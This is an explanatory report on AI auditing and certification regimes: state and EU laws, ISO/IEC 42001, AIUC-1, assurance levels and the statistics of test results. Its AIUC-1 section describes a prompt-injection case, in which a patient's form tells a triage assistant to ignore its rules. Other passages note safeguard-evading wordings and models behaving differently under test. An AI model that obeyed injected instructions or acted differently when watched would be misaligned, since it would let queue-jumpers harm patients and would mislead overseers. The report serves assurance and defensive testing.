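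The enacted text, as CalMatters reproduces it, is much more modest than earlier versions. It drops the certificates in the 2025 bill. A later version would have created a state commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems, but the final version gives the work to an existing agency, which will mainly identify standards that others have written. The agency must also state prominently that its publications are not recommendations or endorsements of any AI system.

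Legislators also changed the definition of a "covered AI audit". An earlier version of SB 813 defined it as an audit of whether an AI system or model met the minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. The enacted version defines it as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply. The earlier definition would have required an auditor to establish whether the triage assistant was safe enough. An auditor can now meet the definition by checking the software firm's procedures, and could find them in order yet miss a dangerous fault, as at Davis-Besse. An IVO still has to show that it can assess the risks of AI systems, so it may offer more than the definition requires.

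AB 1405 applies to auditors whether or not they become IVOs. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements and give each client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

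The legislature also weakened this law before passing it. An earlier version would have opened the registry in 2027, barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and barred them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their work on it ends. A more general rule bars audits where a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. That rule may catch the worst cases, but a fixed period would have been easier to follow and enforce.

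SB 813 does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and failing to follow a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. An audit also brings no special protection in court, so California companies will need another reason to hire an IVO, such as a customer or insurer that requires one.

Illinois will require audits but has no system for approving auditors. California will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) to do audits, but hiring one is voluntary. A developer with offices in San Francisco could meet its Illinois duty by hiring a Californian IVO, and SB 813 encourages California's agency to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere. But California's criteria for IVOs are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, so developers will probably have to choose their first Illinois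 auditors before California has designated any.

### The White House accord and the drafts in Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

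- **Controls on the model.** Staff monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They look for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure that models do not enter other computer systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal check.** Another team confirms that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
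- **An external check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Large banks divide the work in a similar way. This helps because the engineers who run a safety test may not want to tell their manager that it failed. A separate team checks their work, and an outside auditor can check that team and report problems to directors whose bonuses don't depend on the product's launch. The accord goes further than Illinois in one respect, because it asks the external assessor to judge whether the controls work, while an Illinois auditor mainly has to judge whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework.

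But nobody can enforce the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A company that skipped the external check would face embarrassment if anyone found out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the people involved disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

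The accord could still have an indirect legal effect. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Illinois requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate the industry's agreed best practices, so a practice settled at these meetings could become part of an Illinois audit. Companies could then write part of the standard their own auditors use. From 2027 Illinois will also penalise materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a large developer falsely claimed that an outside auditor had checked its controls for such risks, the attorney general could sue over the claim, but not over the broken promise itself.

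The White House has also prepared a framework for vetting frontier models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August 2026 but had no plans to publish it. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because a developer could train a model to pass a test whose questions it knew, but officials could still publish what they test for and what happens when a model does badly. Without those details, a hospital that hears a model has been through the process cannot tell what that means.

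Congress has several stronger proposals. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a week in June 2026 when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft called the Great American AI Act. Anthropic circulated a bill in October. None of these drafts imposes a duty on any developer, and their terms may change as much as those of SB 813 did.

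A federal law could replace the state audits. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. If a federal law or guidance document requires equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports, Illinois can let developers follow it instead of the state's own rules. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal requirements also breaks Illinois law. The accord would probably not qualify, since it lacks a comparable duty to report incidents.

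### The European Union: notified bodies for a few systems

The AI Act lets developers assess most high-risk systems themselves. It requires assessment by a notified body only in certain cases.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as some that identify people by their faces, where the developer has fully applied official EU standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
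| Biometric systems where those standards do not exist or the developer has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Other uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and emergency triage | The developer |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

The EU AI Act's Annex VII assessment procedure applies in full only to biometric systems. When the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use such a system, a public authority replaces the private notified body.

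A developer that assesses its own system must check its quality management system and technical documentation against the EU AI Act, sign a declaration that the AI system complies, and put the CE mark on the system. Regulators can inspect the system later and fine a developer whose declaration was wrong. Lawmakers limited the role of certifiers at first because, according to the Act's preamble, certifiers had little experience with this kind of AI. The European Commission can extend compulsory assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses without a new Act, but it must consider whether there are enough competent bodies.

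The triage assistant shows how the categories can overlap. Under the AI Act alone, the software firm could assess the assistant itself. But software that helps decide how urgently a patient needs treatment will often count as a medical device. EU medical device law, which is older than the AI Act, usually requires a notified body to assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The firm would then need an outside assessor, though it would not need one for a similar program that ranked job applicants.

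A certifier must apply to a national authority to become a notified body under the AI Act, even if it already assesses lifts or medical devices under other laws. It must show that it is independent, competent and insured. The Commission publishes the names of notified bodies and the kinds of product each may assess, so a developer can check a certifier's status before paying for an assessment. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, developers have had little reason to hurry and certifiers have had little business.

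The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not involve notified bodies. Developers must test models that pose systemic risk and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers goes further by calling for qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. Developers that decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, can use other means to show that they comply with the Act.

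The Commission itself checks compliance. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate models, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. It can require access to a model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer, up to the same limits as for high-risk systems.

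For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the 3% limit would allow a fine of €300 million, about a hundred times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois. But every large developer in Illinois will have an outside audit each year. In the EU, the Commission decides which models to evaluate, so a developer does not know whether or when an evaluation will come.

### New York City's test of compulsory audits

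New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower than the other laws, but it is the only one of them with several years of results. It covers employers and employment agencies that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

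Under Local Law 144, the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's ratio is 0.7. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied. Rejected candidates could use the published ratio as evidence in a discrimination claim under other laws, which gives employers a good reason to avoid publishing.

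Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for them, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports, posted by fewer than one employer in 20, and 13 notices to candidates.

This does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law, since some may not have used automated tools at all. The law also applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer can decide that its managers give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, interpreted it in its own favour or never used such software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

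The city can investigate, but the New York State Comptroller's office found in December 2025 that the city had done so poorly. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain about a missing audit. Those who did know might still have failed to reach the department, because three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline were misdirected. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

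Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Its thresholds depend on revenue and computing power, not on how much weight a manager gives to a score, and only a few companies will meet them. Anyone will be able to spot a missing audit by comparing the state's list of developers with the audit reports on their websites. It will be much harder to spot an audit that was published on time but done badly by an inexperienced auditor. New York's regulator missed most of the possible violations at 32 companies, even though much of the evidence was on public websites. The Illinois attorney general will have to judge audits of some of the most complex software in the world, possibly from redacted copies.

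## What can an AI certificate show today?

A software firm that wants to reassure hospitals about its triage assistant can already get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or, if the product works as an agent, an AIUC-1 certificate. All three are useful to a hospital, but only AIUC-1 requires an outsider to test how the AI behaves. Frontier AI developers also let outside evaluators test their models, but this usually produces a report rather than a certificate.

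| Document | What the assessor examines | Who issues it | Does an outsider have to test the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI | A certifier | No |
| SOC 2 report | A supplier's controls, mainly over data and security | An accounting firm | No |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the controls around it | The company that wrote the standard | Yes |

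### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so each organisation decides how accurate its AI systems should be. According to CEPA, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, though some cover only parts of a company's AI operations. In BSI research published in October 2025, 26% of business leaders said their organisations were taking steps to align with the standard. Aligning requires no outside check, so this figure is a poor guide to how many organisations hold certificates.

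Certifiers of AI management systems follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes the newer standard as a way to harmonise certifiers' technical competence.

Accreditation to certify AI management is broad. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI lists 38 industries in which BSI may certify general quality management, and excludes nuclear power generation. For AI management, it lists four roles (developer, provider, user and producer) but no industries. BSI can therefore certify a hospital, the firm that sells it a triage assistant and a company that recommends films under the same entry, though BSI must still find auditors who understand each client's work.

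UKAS accredited BSI to certify AI management systems between September and 17 November 2025. In September, UKAS still listed BSI among seven certifiers nearing the end of the process, and BSI announced its accreditation on 17 November. CEPA gives the date as January 2026, and BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported the news on 27 January. UKAS confirms that BSI was the first certifier it accredited for this standard.

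A firm can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation. BSI (2024) certified KPMG Australia in November 2024, a month before announcing its own first accreditation, from the Dutch accreditor. Accreditors watch applicants at work before approving them, so this order of events is not suspicious in itself. Other firms may never apply for accreditation. BSI has warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. The warning helps BSI's own business, but buyers can easily check providers against UKAS's public list.

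Even an accredited certificate can miss a lot. Suppose the software firm's procedure requires staff to test each new version of the triage assistant on 500 past cases, and the head of safety to approve the results. The auditor picks three recent versions, finds a test report and a signature for each, and interviews the head of safety, who understands the results well. Everyone has followed the rules, and the certifier grants the certificate.

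But only 12 of the 500 cases were heart attacks, and all 12 patients had chest pain. Nobody has tested the assistant on a patient with pain only in the jaw and upper abdomen. ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how many heart attacks a test should include, or which kinds. A cardiologist on the audit team might have asked about the missing cases, but an expert in management systems might not have. The hospital also cannot learn from the certificate how often the assistant is wrong, or whether an uncertified competitor is more accurate.

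A new European standard also concentrates on management. CEPA reports that in July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard designed to help companies comply with the AI Act. It covers how developers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. It overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but cannot replace it. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both, though small suppliers may struggle to afford this.

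### AIUC-1 and tests of AI agents

AIUC-1 is closer to a product certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures AI agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about several earlier certificates, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

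The software firm would first specify which agent it wanted certified. An auditor would then review the firm's legal, operational and technical controls. Sensiba, which offers these audits, says the auditor must examine the agent's code, settings and logs in live use. AIUC runs the technical tests, which involve thousands of adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make the agent fail). Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors and has earned the certificate, says the test scenarios come from real incidents.

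CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists several tests that outsiders must repeat at least every three months. For a triage assistant that can also book heart tests, they might work like this:

- For outputs outside the product's scope, a tester asks for tax advice and checks that the assistant declines.
- For high-risk outputs, the tester asks what dose of a patient's medicine would be lethal.
- For hallucinations, in which an AI system presents invented information as fact, the tester enters a very short description and checks whether the assistant adds symptoms that the patient never mentioned.
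- For tool calls, which are an agent's commands to other software, the tester tries to make the assistant open another patient's record or cancel somebody's appointment.

AIUC-1 also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that the AI will read. For example, a patient could use the hospital's online form to tell the assistant to ignore its rules and rank the case as urgent. If the assistant follows this instruction, patients who know the trick can jump the queue.

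An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would not be required to look for any of these faults. But the tests are better at finding misbehaviour than ordinary mistakes. An assistant that never invents a symptom, leaks a record or obeys a hidden instruction could still rank a heart attack as less urgent than it is.

Zeltser identifies other limits. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what to certify and which tools and data to include. A supplier can meet some of the requirements on safety and society with documents alone. AIUC approves the auditors, while an outside accreditor checks certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, which creates conflicts of interest. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

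Accountants are now adding AIUC-1 to their own services. The accountants' body AICPA has formed a partnership with AIUC, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 19 October 2026). Desai (2026) explains in *Schellman CEO* that the joint service pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. She calls it "a promising step", but she runs Schellman, the first firm to become an AIUC-1 auditor, and so stands to gain from it. The service is still being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

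Some companies already hold all three documents. Fieldguide had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a type 2 SOC 2 report before it got its AIUC-1 certificate in May 2026. If the software firm held all three, the hospital would have evidence that the firm managed AI in an organised way, that its data controls had worked for a period, and that the assistant had withstood a set of attacks. The hospital would still have to ask how many heart attacks the assistant misses.

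### Four levels of assurance

The model underneath the assistant raises a different problem, because outsiders may see very little of how its developer works. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit of a frontier developer. The levels are not a certification scheme, and the accompanying cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor must assume | Cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
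|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside, and a few internal documents | The developer's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the inside of important systems, safety records and staff in several departments | The samples are typical, and the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
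| AAL-3, high | Years | The inside of every model, and any process, decision or relevant employee | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware, with inspections at short notice | Nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers did not foresee | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

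An AAL-1 auditor sends requests to the model and studies the replies. The auditor can also read the reasoning the model writes before answering, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests to see what the model might do if someone got past them. After three weeks, the auditor might report that it "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That conclusion is useful, but it depends on how hard the auditor tried, and a more skilled team might have found abilities that the first one missed. An AAL-1 auditor is also unlikely to discover that staff ignore documented procedures, or that the developer has secretly trained another model.

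An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the model on sale is the one the developer tested. The auditor can catch sloppy work or a developer that published only its best results, but would probably miss a careful fraud, because the auditor sees only samples and the developer could keep the evidence out of them.

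Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Outside assessments tend to be short and focus on one system, and assessors lack a standard way to do more. For AAL-2 to become routine, developers would need ways to protect trade secrets while giving auditors access to them, and auditors would need to agree on their procedures. An AAL-1 assessment would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other professions. Brundage and colleagues still recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it is better than a developer's own word, and they recommend AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers.

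Illinois's audit law does not use these levels. Auditors will have a right to the kind of internal documents that AAL-2 requires, but the law does not specify how much they must test the models. Two audits could therefore comply with the law but deserve very different amounts of trust.

AAL-3 is out of reach partly because the auditor must rule out a large secret training run. That requires compute accounting, and a reliable record of what the developer used its chips for is technically difficult to produce. Auditors would also need to examine trained models closely without exposing them to theft. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried software for this purpose with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The institutions that AAL-3 requires don't exist yet either. Someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor, and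 an oversight body would have to read the full reports and inspect the audits.

AAL-4 audits are meant to work even if a rich and determined developer is trying to cheat. Auditors could no longer trust the developer's logs, or even its chips, so they would need hardware that can prove which programs it has run, records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and permission to take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Several independent teams would check the same facts, and employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and think such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China, but a hospital buying a triage assistant doesn't need them.

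A correct audit at any of the lower levels can mislead people if it covers the wrong thing. A frontier developer may have a well-tested public model, a version with weaker safeguards for one large customer, and an internal tool with access to far more of the company's systems. An auditor who studied only the public model could honestly report good results and miss the greatest danger. A developer may also protect its public service well but store the trained model carelessly, and a thief who copied the model could run it without the safeguards the auditor had praised. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company.

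Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks proposals like this one combine two jobs that require different skills. Some assessors produce new facts, for example by attacking a model's safeguards. Others judge whether existing evidence supports the developer's conclusion. He sees little reason for one organisation to do both. He also distinguishes reports that present their evidence from those in which an assessor reads secret material and tells the public only that the risks look acceptable. An assurance level would show readers how much an auditor had seen, but it would not let them check whether the auditor's conclusion was right.

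### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a certifier tests the triage assistant on 3,000 cases and finds no dangerous mistakes. The assistant may still make them. If it fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

To find how high the failure rate could plausibly be, the certifier looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05)*, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, *ln(1 − p)* is almost the same as −*p*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore:

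*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

With 3,000 clean cases, the bound is 3 ÷ 3,000, or one failure in every 1,000 uses. If hospitals used the assistant a million times a day, the certifier could not rule out as many as 1,000 dangerous mistakes a day at the usual level of confidence. This figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the actual number could be far lower or even zero.

| Cases with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day in a million uses |
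|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many cases, which soon becomes impractical if people have to check the answers. A doctor who spent one minute on each of three million cases would need 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. A computer program could mark the answers faster, but the certifier would have to find out how often the program was wrong.

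The bound is also much weaker for uncommon types of patients. If only 30 of the 3,000 cases were heart attacks without chest pain, and the assistant recognised all 30, it could still plausibly miss about one in ten such patients. A certificate that gave only the overall result would not show this. The certifier should report the number of cases for each important group and add more cases where a mistake would be most harmful.

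All these figures assume that the test cases are an independent random sample of the cases the assistant will handle in use. A certifier could come close to this by drawing records at random from hospitals like those that will buy the product. A certifier that writes 100 cases and rewords each 30 times also has 3,000 results, but they are not independent, because an assistant that handles one version of a case correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as 100 cases would, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%.

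The calculation also fails when the assistant's use differs from the test. The assistant may have been tested on full descriptions written by nurses in English, while a hospital gives it short notes that patients have typed in several languages. The 3,000 results are almost no evidence of how well it handles those notes, and testing it on more of the nurses' descriptions would not help. AI models may also behave differently during tests than in ordinary use.

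Deliberate attackers break the assumption because they do not choose their inputs at random. Someone who wants to get past a model's safeguards can try thousands of wordings, keep the one that works and share it with others. A failure that would occur once in a million ordinary requests could then occur almost every time for people who know the wording. AIUC-1's thousands of adversarial prompts can therefore show that certain attacks failed, but dividing three by the number of prompts would not give the next attacker's chance of success. For tests of this kind, a certificate would be more informative if it stated how skilled the testers were, how long they worked and what access they had.

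### Do the tests measure the right thing?

A large, well-chosen sample is of little use if the test measures the wrong ability. Researchers call a test valid when it measures what they want it to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes several ways current tests of frontier models can fall short. The forum is an industry body for frontier developers, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the weaknesses of its members' tests.

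A model's correct answers to difficult questions about dangerous microbes could reflect general knowledge of microbiology rather than an ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Computer security tests have a similar problem. Evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. A model that does well may be able to attack real companies, or it may just be good at puzzles. A test's difficulty also matters, because a very easy test gives no warning of growing danger and a very hard one can miss existing risks.

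Small details can also change a test's result. When outsiders repeat a developer's tests, they often find mistakes in how it ran them, bias in how it scored the answers, or a surprising sensitivity to slight changes in wording. Results may also depend on the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much its answers vary. Even with identical settings, a model may answer the same question differently each time. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors have no shared technical standards for testing what frontier models can do, which makes their results hard to compare. If one evaluator gives a model 80% and another gives a competitor 75%, the difference may come from how they tested the models.

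The report draws on developers' experience and does not measure how common these problems are, but it does suggest how a certifier could look for them. A certifier can repeat a test to find errors in how the developer ran it, and review the test's design to find out whether it measures the wrong thing. It needs to do both because neither check finds the other kind of error, and ideally it should add tests of its own that the developer has not seen. Exact repetition is often difficult because it requires a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the questions and scoring rules.

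Certifiers can test narrow products more convincingly than frontier models. They can check a triage assistant's suggestions against patients' diagnoses, but they can't run a similar test of how much a frontier model helps someone build a biological weapon, because nobody will let a volunteer build one. A certificate that the assistant recognised 97 of 100 heart attacks in a specified group of patients would deserve more trust than a certificate that a frontier model poses no serious biological risk, even if equally capable people did both assessments.

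### Who can do the work?

The number of accredited certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 is growing. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers nearing accreditation and 12 more working through their applications. At least four of the seven have since been accredited: BSI, TUV UK, LRQA and ISOQAR. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March. In the United States, the accreditor ANAB approved Schellman first for the standard, and BSI (2026) announced its own ANAB approval in March 2026.

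The Frontier Model Forum reported in August 2025 that few outside groups could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. The work requires people who understand how developers build the models, specialists in subjects such as biology and computer security, and secure ways to handle confidential material. A company that certifies quality management in factories cannot meet all these requirements by giving its auditors a short course. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with different grades and specialities.

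*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) examines what training AI assessors should have. The study is a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. It draws on interviews with 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, work on standards, or provide training and certification.

The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical and legal knowledge and experience in managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and how to apply it. Desai says that in her work, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while people with auditing backgrounds know how to examine management and weigh evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system, and the industry has not agreed on what qualifications to require.

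Many interviewees wanted some form of certification for assessors, as doctors and lawyers have, but disagreed on who should provide it. They also warned that certification might not make assessors' methods consistent, since two people could pass the same exam and still test a triage assistant in different ways. Some interviewees valued written standards for making clear what an assessment should cover, while others found them restrictive. An assessor with a checklist may have little time, or no permission, to investigate a danger that is not on it.

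Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common these opinions are. Most interviewees work in the field and could benefit if it became a recognised profession, so their doubts about certification are more persuasive than their support for it.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate training tracks on top of a common core, because someone who assesses a bank's lending software needs different knowledge from someone who assesses a social media site. They also recommend that some standards apply broadly and others cover particular uses. Under this system, the hospital could look for an assessor with a qualification in medical AI and expect that person to know that some heart attacks begin with pain in the jaw.

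According to UKAS, the British government published a plan in September 2025 to make AI assurance a profession, improve training and pay for new methods through an innovation fund. Groves and colleagues expect regulation and customers' demands to do more than training schemes to build the profession, since few people will spend years qualifying for work that nobody has to buy. From January 2028, Illinois will require audits of only a few developers, but each audit will need a team with most of these skills.

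## How can a certificate stay valid when the AI system keeps changing?

Even well-qualified assessors can vouch only for the version of a system they examined. In the hospital case, the model developer updated its model a week before the patient arrived, so a certificate for the triage assistant, however thorough, would have described a version no longer in use.

A certificate can go out of date in three ways. The system can change. Its use can change while the software stays the same, for example if a hospital that bought an AI assistant for nurses lets patients type in their own symptoms. Knowledge of the risks can also change. If attackers find a new trick, or researchers discover that a common test misses a dangerous fault, a product may meet the standard and still be unsafe.

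Requiring a full assessment after every change would be simplest, but firms might respond by never updating their products. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell AI medical devices in Europe with a model that never changes. Such a model is easy to certify, but it can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change. Certifiers and regulators have therefore looked for ways to allow some changes without another full assessment.

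### Common Criteria: minor and major changes

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory evaluates one version of a product against a document listing its claimed security functions, and a national authority issues the certificate. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the scheme, sets out what happens when the developer changes the product.

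The developer lists every change since the certified version and works out which parts of the original evidence each one affects, such as the design documents, the tests or the analysis of weaknesses. It updates that evidence, repeats its own tests, and sends an impact analysis report to the authority that issued the certificate. The authority decides whether the change is minor or major.

If the change is minor, the authority adds the new version to the certificate's public listing and publishes a short report on what changed. A laboratory doesn't retest the product, but it must check any changes to how the developer builds and delivers it. If the change is major, a laboratory evaluates the new version, reusing any earlier results that still apply. The new version then gets its own certificate and becomes the baseline for later changes.

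A few lines of code can undermine a product's security and a large rewrite may leave it intact, so the size of a change does not determine whether it counts as minor or major. Renaming a product is minor, adding a security function to the list of claims is major, and fixing a bug could be either. CCDB acknowledges that there is no fixed method for deciding.

A developer might try to pass off one large change as a series of small ones. The rules therefore treat a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect is major. IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, tells developers to check the total change since the original certificate as well as the latest change. Developers can generally use the minor-change route for only two years after certification.

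Critics have long complained that certificates arrive after a newer version of the product is already out. Windows 2000 received its Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, a year after Microsoft released its successor, Windows XP. The route for minor changes helps with small patches, but a major new version still has to wait for a laboratory to evaluate it. Customers may then have to choose between a certified old version and a more secure new one. Many AI developers release new models more often than Microsoft released new versions of Windows, so the same delay would matter more.

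### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

Manufacturers of AI medical devices normally need a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, they can get approval for specific future changes when they first apply to sell the device.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The current version, issued in August 2025, keeps these three parts. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

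Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain its device on new patient records. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on separate data. It can release the new version under the plan only if that version reaches the scores set in the plan. When it releases the new version, it records the change and tells users what is different. A manufacturer that ignores the plan is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can seek a court order to stop sales or seize the devices.

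The guidance recommends that the plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may include retraining to improve accuracy, supporting a different make of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients the device already serves. The device must keep the same intended use. The FDA will consider automatic updates, preferably within clear limits. Changing the plan itself generally requires another review.

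One manufacturer followed a plan when it updated Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The manufacturer put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. For a triage assistant, this last check could reveal an increase in missed heart attacks among women even if overall accuracy had improved.

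In 2024, 28 of 168 newly authorised AI devices (16.7%) had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA finalised its guidance only that December, so the share may have risen since. The figure can't show whether devices with plans stay safer or more accurate than others.

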